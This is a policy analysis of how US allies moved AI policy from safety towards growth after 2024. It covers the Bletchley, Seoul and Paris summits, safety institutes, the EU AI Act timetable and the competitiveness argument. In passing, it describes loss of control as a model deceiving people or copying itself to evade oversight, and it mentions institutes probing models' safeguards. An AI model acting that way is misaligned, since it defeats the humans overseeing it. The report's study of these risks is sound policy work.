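# From AI safety to growth: how US allies changed course after 2024

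## What US allies had promised on AI safety by the end of 2024

Between late 2024 and 2026, the United Kingdom, the European Union, South Korea, Japan and Canada gave economic growth and AI adoption more weight in policies that had earlier put safety first. All five are allies or close partners of the United States, where most leading AI developers are based. The change was most visible at an international summit in Paris in February 2025. Several of these governments moved back towards safety measures in the second half of 2026, so the extent of the change is still disputed.

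A government turns from safety to growth when its priority shifts from preventing harm by AI to winning investment and adoption. It starts from a safety-first posture, the view that rules or tests for AI should come before or alongside efforts to spread its use.

A government can shift from AI safety to growth in what it says, in the duties, deadlines and penalties it sets for companies, and in where it puts money and staff. One can change without the others, so each needs its own baseline. A government could drop "safety" from an institute's name and raise its budget in the same year, or keep signing declarations about catastrophic risk while postponing the law meant to deal with it. At the end of 2024, all five allies had signed strongly worded declarations, but only the EU and South Korea had passed AI laws, and no company yet had duties under either. Spending on safety institutes was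 small, with the UK as the main exception.

### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

US allies made these promises mostly at two summits. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint text with the EU, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It focused mainly on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or failures of control, and were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

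The allies' commitments on these risks were modest and included no promise to pass a law. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own risk-based policies, recognising that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

On the second day a smaller group went further. Ten countries and the EU, including all five allies but not China, met ten AI companies and company divisions, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that developers and governments should assess the risks of new frontier models before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders, as well as developers, carry out these tests, and planned to invest in public testing capacity, "depending on their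 circumstances".

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government documents, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement of intent to build an international network of safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which contains the most specific pledge of the period. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They gave two examples of severe risk. One was a model that gives meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.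 The other was loss of control, meaning a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

Sixteen companies made parallel pledges in Seoul. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company was to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment;
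- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if no safeguard could do so;
- publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit.

The companies would set their own limits. Governments could give input "as appropriate", and the text singles out a company's home government, where it has its headquarters. Only four of the sixteen companies had headquarters in the five allied jurisdictions: Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. For most of the others, the home government was the US government.

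The pledge carried no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety that began at Bletchley, welcomed it. But he said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. What companies did later partly supports his point. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index maintained by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

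### What a safety institute does and cannot do

Governments set up AI safety institutes to carry out the pledged testing. These public bodies test advanced models and study their risks, usually without power to regulate. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024. The EU gave similar work to its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models.

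The UK's AI Safety Institute, the most developed of the institutes, set out its method early on (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It could not test every model, so it chose among them by estimated danger, based on the computing power used in training and how widely the developer planned to release the model. Staff used large sets of automated questions to gauge quickly what a model could do. Experts also tried to get harmful help from it and to break its safeguards. Other studies compared what people could achieve with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search, and further tests covered AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. In one early result, the accuracy of the language models tested on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, evaluated 16 models in its first year,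 according to its own account, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, ruled out regulatory powers and any responsibility for companies' release decisions. The institute does not certify models as safe either, and calls itself a "secondary check". It also relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, but three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). But by November, the institute could name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that had worked with it on tests, and the government was planning to establish the institute in law.

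Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found the same lack of regulatory powers in the British, American and Japanese institutes, with the EU's AI Office as the clear exception. They saw advantages in this, since a small technical body without such powers can hire specialists, move quickly and stay out of political fights. The drawback, which matters for what happened after 2024, is that a government can rename such a body or give it new tasks without asking parliament, as the UK did when it renamed its institute in February 2025.

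The funding figures for this period are rough. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts most institutes' budgets at around $10 million a year, with 20 to 30 staff at the more established ones. It gives the UK's budget as about £50 million a year. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million for the UK until 2030, which would come to well under half as much annually. They also list €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office and C$50 million for Canada, but could not find a clear figure for Japan. Any claim that a government later cut or raised its spending on safety therefore needs to state which figure it uses as the baseline.

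### The EU AI Act and its original timetable

Among US allies, only the EU had a large body of binding rules on AI, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls the law the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Like product-safety law, it imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses.

The Act's original text bans eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The next tier covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive areas or in regulated products. Examples include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, and an AI component in a surgical robot. Before selling these systems, companies must manage the risks, document the design, check the quality of the data and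 make human oversight possible. Chatbots and synthetic media have lighter transparency duties, under which people should know when they are talking to a machine and deepfakes need a label. Most other AI carries no new duties.

General-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can serve many tasks, have a separate chapter because their danger does not depend on any single use. Every provider must supply technical documentation, respect copyright rules and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. At the end of 2024, it was still unclear what these duties would mean in practice. The AI Office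 had until 2 May 2025 to produce a code of practice for the companies concerned. CSIS pointed out that almost all of these companies were American.

Fines could reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice and 3% for breaches of other obligations, according to the Commission's announcement, which EUbusiness reprinted.

The duties were to take effect in stages. The dates below come from the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from the text of the law, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Article 113*.

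| Original date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices; staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; national authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including listed high-risk uses and transparency; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

The Act's original timetable already included a gradual start, chosen well before anyone asked Europe to delay it. Providers of general-purpose models would have duties from August 2025 but face no fines under the Act for the first year. Providers with models already on the market had two more years to comply, until August 2027, under the rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Later delays therefore count as a change of course only if they depart from these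 dates. One such delay came in 2026, and the updated version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs to August 2028.

### Where the other four stood

The UK's Labour government took office in July 2024 and set out its programme for the parliamentary session in that month's King's Speech. The government said it would seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not published a draft by the end of the year.

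Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. Two and a half years later, the bill was still before a committee of the House of Commons.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, to take effect in January 2026. The act combined support for the AI industry with duties for high-impact AI, meaning AI that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights.

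Japan relied on voluntary guidelines for business in 2024 while it debated whether to legislate. Early that year, members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted an outline of binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, and in the summer a government study group began considering legislation. The group's draft report in December leaned towards existing laws and voluntary effort, so Japan had little to reverse later, at least in its rules.

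### Growth aims before 2025

These governments had always treated safety as one goal among several. The Bletchley signatories opened their declaration with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. In Seoul, leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, and ministers said they intended to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. On the day the AI Act entered into force, the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) presented it as a way to encourage the uptake of AI and create a supportive environment for innovation and investment.

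Many officials defended safety work as a route to growth. British ministers expected their institute to "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." "Safety first" therefore fairly describes a tendency to take up tests and rules early, but governments never pursued safety to the exclusion of growth. A speech about growth in 2025 is weak evidence by itself that a government changed course, since the same ministries gave such speeches in 2023. Better evidence is something that a government dropped, postponed or stopped funding.

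The emphasis on safety had begun to weaken before 2025. Araujo and colleagues noted in October 2024 that France, the next host, had turned the AI Safety Summit into an "AI Action Summit" that focused more on innovation, and they thought a second wave of AI safety institutes might follow that example. Shortly before the institutes' first joint meeting that November, CSIS wrote that the summits were "steadily shifting" towards adoption and innovation. It reported that safety would be one of five topics at the Paris summit.

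## The Paris summit of February 2025

France hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes. The other four, according to Table.Media's *AI Action Summit* (2025), were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The Seoul summit had already dropped the word "safety" from its title, and its hosts had made innovation and inclusion core pillars, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, noted.

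The Paris summit was also much larger than Bletchley, which the UK had capped at 100 people. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. CSIS thought the size made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors. Some of the final text's vagueness may therefore come from the number of governments involved rather than from a change in their priorities.

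### What the declaration kept and left out

The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. In one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

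| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Severe risks in the text | Catastrophic harm from misuse or failures of control | Chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | None |
| Governments' main safety pledge | Study the risks together; develop national policies | Identify thresholds for severe risk | Keep addressing risks to information integrity |
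| Signatories of the widest text | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

The Paris statement's most telling omission is the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then. It also does not mention testing by safety institutes or loss of control. The signatories still wanted AI to be "safe" and withdrew none of their earlier pledges, but they took on no new tasks concerning severe risks. CSIS wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which slightly overstates the change.

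The signatories were more specific on other subjects. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. Alongside the declaration, France and two UN bodies led a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). CSIS judged that the declaration contained comparatively few concrete actions.

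Canada, Japan, South Korea, the EU, China and India all signed. *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, by the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, lists six countries that had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Paris: the US, the UK, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains four main points. Vance said the US would keep its AI the world's "gold standard" and be the preferred partner of other countries. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would create jobs.

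Vance argued that heavy rules deter innovators from taking risks. He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment, and cited an estimate that the United States would receive over half of the roughly $700 billion spent on AI in 2028. He also said that when large companies ask for safety rules, politicians should question whether those rules benefit the public or protect the companies that already dominate the market.

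Vance criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs. He did not name the AI Act, whose first bans had begun to apply only nine days earlier. He used the older digital laws as evidence for his prediction of what AI regulation would do.

Vance told allies that the US wanted to work with everyone present, and that other countries could follow its regulatory model "if it makes sense for your nations". He hoped that Europeans in particular would approach AI with optimism. But he said he was troubled by reports that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and declared that America "cannot and will not accept that". He also warned against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian states. He did not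 say what would happen to a country that ignored him; US trade measures came later.

Near the end of the speech, Vance added that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window", but that "focus matters". Most listeners remembered his earlier line that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The Associated Press report *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

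### European promises of money and simpler rules

European leaders were already moving in the same direction. The day before Vance spoke, French President Emmanuel Macron said "We will simplify" and that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", the Gulf Times reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, also promised simpler rules, applied in a business-friendly way. Neither can have been responding to Vance's speech, although pressure on the EU had grown since President Trump scrapped his predecessor's AI safety measures in January.

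Macron's model was the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, which France completed in five years after the 2019 fire. According to the German broadcaster DW, he took from it the need to set a clear timeline, streamline all procedures and put somebody in charge. But he also told the closing session that AI needed regulation to be trusted, DW reported. CSIS saw a change in what he defended, however, because he described a European model that protects intellectual property, creativity and children, and left out fundamental rights and safety, which had been central to EU policy since 2020.

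Macron also announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France over the coming years, attracted partly by the country's nuclear electricity. "Plug, baby, plug," he told investors, playing on Trump's slogan about drilling for oil.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who left without hearing her. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. According to CSIS, a private initiative of more than 60 companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this. The Commission's plan would add the other €50 billion.

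InvestAI included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) describes plans for four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips.

Most of the money in both announcements was private, so the totals are weaker evidence of a shift in government budgets than they appear. Building new computing centres did not require weaker safety rules either. The summit changed no laws, and the promises to simplify rules did not specify which duties would be removed.

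### Why the US and the UK did not sign

The US gave no official reason for refusing to sign. CSIS reported that the US objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

A UK government spokesperson said the country did not sign because the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address harder questions about national security and the challenge AI poses to it, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" and denied that its decision was linked to the US decision, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

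In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated both objections. She wrote that the UK had agreed with much of the declaration, had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and still intended to bring forward AI legislation.

There is still reason to suspect that the UK was following the United States. The two governments refused the same text at the same time, and the UK did not publicly identify a passage it could not accept. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The UK's demand for practical clarity is also odd because the Bletchley Declaration, which it wrote, left each government to choose its own policies. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be a signal to the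 market and trade partners rather than a major shift in policy.

However, the British and US governments wanted opposite things from the summit statement. The Law Gazette wrote that they declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", as the UK found the statement too weak, whereas Vance used his speech to attack overly cautious regulation. Britain also signed the summit's agreement on sustainability, although environmental language was reportedly one of Washington's objections to the statement. Britain's complaint about national security is consistent with its decision days later to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the renaming can also be read as a gesture to Washington.

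The UK probably had a genuine but mild objection, of a kind that governments often set aside, and the American refusal to sign probably made it easier to act on. This is a judgement about motives that the public statements cannot settle. Whatever the motives, the UK's refusal is weak evidence of a turn from safety to growth, because the UK said that the declaration did too little on security, and signing it would not have committed the country to any new safety measure. The refusal did do some harm to Britain's reputation. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued on the day of the decision that it damaged the country's credibility on trustworthy AI, in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

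### A missed chance or a correction

Safety researchers were angry before the summit began. The newsletter Transformer published a leaked draft of the declaration the week before, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the final version was identical. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign. Yoshua Bengio wrote that leaders needed to take the major risks shown by science much more seriously and that "the summit missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

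Company heads disagreed among themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a "missed opportunity", though he wanted more attention to democracies' lead in AI and to economic upheaval as well as to risks. Google's Sundar Pichai, by contrast, said "The biggest risk could be missing out." Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI wanted Europeans to adopt the technology faster. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in discussing safety.

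Other critics would have been just as unhappy with another summit like Bletchley. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wanted action on existing harms such as bias and privacy violations, and on unequal access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that on fundamental rights, signatories had "just committed to talking more". She put part of the blame on procedure, since a text drafted by so many countries tends to shrink to what all of them can accept. Both spoke to Davies (2025) for *'Devoid of any meaning'*.

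The organisers thought that the earlier summits had been too narrow. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, credited them with gathering voluntary commitments, but wanted to move on to concrete projects and include people beyond a small circle of experts. She thought jobs, the environment and AI for public benefit deserved a place next to catastrophic risk, and she saw no evidence yet that AI could escape human control. Some outside commentators agreed. An article in Tech Policy Press welcomed the sidelining of "far-fetched risks" and regretted only that the US and the UK had not endorsed it. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the move away from the rhetoric of AI safety, but found the summit a missed opportunity.

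The organisers had a fair point about Bletchley, which concentrated on frontier models. It applies less well to Seoul, where ministers had already backed the use of AI in business. Nor does a broader agenda explain why the declaration left out the work on thresholds. Governments could have added jobs and energy to the programme and still reported on what they had promised nine months earlier.

### The safety work that continued

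Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, the most substantial product of Bletchley, at a Paris university on the Thursday before the leaders met. About 100 experts wrote the 298-page report, according to Wildeford. Bengio said that proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was "steadily appearing", and that he feared a loss of control in the longer term, according to The Sun (Malaysia). Transformer lamented that the organisers gave the report only a side event.

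It was one of around 100 side events over some ten days, several of which dealt with loss of control. CSIS found that many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit had done so, but that none presented its framework there. Companies had thus largely met their part of the Seoul timetable, but the declaration did not include the governments' proposals on thresholds.

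Some European officials told CSIS they were so disappointed with the results that they considered asking for no more summits, although India was due to host the next. Before that summit, researchers met in Singapore in late April, and on 8 May they published an agreed list of research areas for containing dangers such as loss of control and easily accessible bioweapons. Max Tegmark, who organised the conference and leads the Future of Life Institute, said "the mood was exactly the opposite of Paris" (The Star, *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*, 2025).

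## The competitiveness argument, premise by premise

The promises of simpler rules that Macron and Virkkunen made in Paris reflect the competitiveness argument, the claim that AI rules hold a country back economically and that governments should therefore loosen, delay or drop them. It has four premises:

1. The country is falling behind in AI and productivity.
2. AI rules are a significant cause.
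3. Loosening them would bring investment or adoption.
4. The gain would outweigh the safety given up.

The first premise has by far the best evidence, but a country can be behind for reasons unrelated to its AI rules. Some governments also feared losing access to the best foreign models if they regulated alone, which is a separate argument.

### How far behind the allies are

The European debate draws heavily on *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cited Draghi's warning about excessive regulatory burdens as part of the background to the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act.

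Draghi found that the gap between EU and US GDP, at constant prices, widened from slightly over 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023, partly because the US population grew faster. Per person, and adjusted for price levels, the gap grew only from 31% to 34%. Lower productivity explains about 70% of the per-person gap. Outside the main computing and communications industries, European productivity roughly kept pace with America's between 2000 and 2019, which is why Draghi concentrated on digital technology.

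In AI the gap is much larger. American companies received 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and EU companies 6%. In a speech a year after the report, Draghi said the US had produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*).

The other allies are behind too. The table uses 2025 data from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The amounts per inhabitant are calculated from rounded population figures.

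| Country | Private AI investment ($ billion) | Per inhabitant ($) | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | about 840 | 1,953 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | about 85 | 172 |
| France | 4.4 | about 64 | 84 |
| Canada | 4.3 | about 103 | 79 |
| Germany | 3.9 | about 47 | 92 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | about 34 | 59 |
| Japan | 1.1 | about 9 | 56 |

Japan is the extreme case. In 2023 it attracted about $680 million in private AI investment, compared with $67 billion in the United States, a ratio of roughly 1 to 100. By 2025 Japan's total had grown by more than 60%, but the ratio was about 1 to 260.

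A few enormous deals inflate the American total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, about a seventh of all US investment that year. The US received 48 times as much money as the UK but had only 11 times as many newly funded companies. The figures also leave out government funding.

More importantly, investment shows where companies build AI but is a poor measure of who uses it. Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th in the world for use of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population. Draghi also cited a European Investment Bank finding that European firms were adopting advanced technologies at a similar pace to American ones, though from a lower base. The first premise therefore holds for building AI but is much weaker for using it.

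### How much of the gap comes from AI rules

Draghi did blame regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that often only large companies, many of them foreign, could afford to comply. He also criticised the AI Act's extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he called the aims of the EU's privacy and AI laws praiseworthy and objected mainly to their complexity and overlaps.

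Regulation was only one of several causes in his account. European research spending had stayed in mature industries such as cars, while American companies moved into software. Differences in national law and taxation made it hard for start-ups to expand across the EU, so they had weaker growth prospects and less use for venture capital. Many promising companies looked for money and customers in the United States instead. Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad.

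Energy was another cause. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and Draghi said in 2025 that power made up as much as 40% of a data centre's operating costs. He also pointed to a shortage of skilled workers.

The AI Act cannot have caused the decline in EU labour productivity relative to the American level, because that decline began in the 1990s. *Seizing the AI Opportunity* (2026), a white paper by eco, a German internet industry association, reports that EU productivity fell from about 95% of the American level to below 80% over thirty years. The Act had been in force for only a month when Draghi published his report, though investors may have reacted earlier, when they saw the law coming.

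Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, goes further and rejects the idea that strict digital rules explain the gap at all. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, names four other causes:

- a fragmented digital market, which stops companies from growing across the EU;
- underdeveloped capital markets;
- harsh bankruptcy laws, which deter founders from taking risks;
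- the lack of an immigration policy that actively attracts foreign talent.

The first two are also in Draghi's report, so he and Bradford disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give regulation. Bradford makes a good case that Europe would trail the United States even without its digital rules, but those rules could still do harm. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) cite evidence that the GDPR privacy law dampened radical innovation and shifted resources towards smaller improvements. (Amazon and Microsoft helped support their project, though they state that the views are their own.) *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), from the think tank Bruegel, takes a position between Draghi and Bradford, describing EU regulation as one potential cause and "probably not the most important".

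Much of the evidence of harm also comes from laws that have little to do with AI safety. Draghi's best-known figure, that European firms pay about 20% more for data than American ones, concerns the GDPR. In Paris, Vance also objected to privacy and online content laws. Copyright law affects which texts and images a developer may use for training, and the Digital Markets Act restrains dominant platforms. A government could relax all of these laws and still require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

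Draghi reported little damage from the parts of the AI Act that already applied. He said in 2025 that the first bans had "landed without major complications" and that the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. He was concerned about the next stage, the duties for high-risk systems. So the second premise is plausible for some privacy rules and for the cumulative burden of digital law, but poorly supported for rules on AI safety.

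### What loosening the rules would bring

If AI laws were a major obstacle to investment, countries without them should attract clearly more of it. In 2025 the UK and Canada had no AI law, South Korea's was not yet in force, and Japan's new law was meant to promote the technology. All four attracted far less investment than the United States. The UK and Canada attracted more per inhabitant than France and Germany, where the AI Act had begun to apply, but South Korea and Japan attracted less. These countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of regulation, but it does show that not having an AI law is not enough to attract investors.

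A comparison within the EU is more informative about adoption, because the same AI Act applies in every member state. In 2025, 42% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in Denmark and 5% in Romania, according to Eurostat figures published by Austria's statistics office, Statistik Austria (2026). The EU average was 20%, up from 13% a year earlier, although the newer figure counts one more type of AI technology. In Germany, the share rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026). The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems did not yet apply in this period, so the figures cannot show how those duties would affect adoption.

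Eurostat also asked companies that did not use AI for their reasons, and the results depend heavily on which companies are counted. Of all non-users, 86% had never considered AI. Only 10% named a lack of expertise, 8% legal uncertainty and 7% data protection. Among companies that had considered AI, those three shares were 70%, 54% and 53%, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

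Both sets of figures are correct. For most non-users, looser rules would change nothing, because they have not started thinking about the law. The research institute IAW (2026) found that companies in the German state of Baden-Württemberg with no plans to use AI mainly said they had no use for it. In a survey of Austrian information and consulting businesses by KMU Forschung Austria (2026), 52% gave the same kind of answer when asked why they did not use or plan to use AI tools. For companies closer to a decision, legal doubts matter a good deal, though in Eurostat's data they matter less than a lack of skills.

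Draghi expected regulation to weigh most on small companies. But *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that, in the Eurostat data, large companies named legal uncertainty slightly more often than medium-sized ones (8.1% against 7.5%). That may be because more large companies had considered AI.

"Legal uncertainty" is also a poor measure of how strict the law is. A company may be unsure about privacy, copyright or liability rather than the AI Act, and may want clearer rules rather than fewer. The surveys partly support the third premise, but only for a minority of companies, and they suggest training staff would help at least as much as changing the law.

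### What a compliance cost amounts to

The estimated saving per company depends heavily on how many companies are assumed to benefit. The EU's November 2025 proposal would simplify paperwork for smaller companies, saving them €225 million a year in total, according to the trade publication eeNews Europe. The EU has 23 million companies, according to Draghi's report. The table shows the saving per company if different shares of them benefit.

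| Companies that benefit | Number | Saving per company each year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23 million | about €10 |
| 1 in 100 | 230,000 | about €980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,000 | about €9,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,300 | about €98,000 |

The first row is certainly too low, because a bakery that has no AI saves nothing. But someone who wants the burden to look heavy can just as easily pick the last row. Company size matters too. A saving of €9,800 is about 2% of annual sales for a start-up that sells €500,000 a year, and 0.02% for a company with sales of €50 million.

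The calculation also leaves out sales lost when a company abandons a product because of the rules, since that company has no compliance costs to count. But it includes the cost of documentation, much of which some companies would keep anyway for their customers or insurers.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that its proposals on AI, data and cybersecurity rules could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Spread over four years, that is €1.25 billion a year, or about 0.007% of an economy of roughly €18 trillion. The Commission expected digital "business wallets", which would make it easier for companies to deal with public authorities, to save up to €150 billion a year if every company used them. Even a fiftieth of that would exceed the yearly savings from simplifying the digital rules. A large economic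 benefit from looser AI rules would therefore have to come from new products and investment, which are much harder to estimate than savings on paperwork.

### Whether the gain outweighs the lost safety

Some savings harm nobody, such as an end to reporting the same information twice, but others leave someone worse off. Bruegel cites an experiment in which removing gender bias from prediction models in online retail raised costs by 8% to 10%. A company that no longer had to remove the bias would save this money at the expense of the people it treated unfairly. Bruegel makes a similar point about the GDPR, which raises the cost of data partly because it is meant to make companies collect less.

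The Commission did not examine these trade-offs closely. According to Bruegel, it put forward its simplification packages without the usual impact assessments, arguing that the packages were too urgent. It had been just as optimistic when adding rules. Bruegel looked at assessments for 14 major digital initiatives since 2019 and found none that mentioned a possible negative effect on growth.

For the most severe risks, the fourth premise depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. A safety rule that cost companies €1.25 billion a year would be worth the money if it reduced the yearly chance of a €1 trillion disaster by one in 800. Whether people believe a rule would do that may depend on how plausible they find it that AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon, and more data on productivity would not settle that disagreement.

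Defenders of regulation often reply that there is no trade-off, because safety rules build the trust that adoption and investment depend on. This argument has some theoretical support. Bruegel cites a model by Lefouili and colleagues in which privacy rules can raise demand enough to encourage innovation, if a large enough share of people care about privacy.

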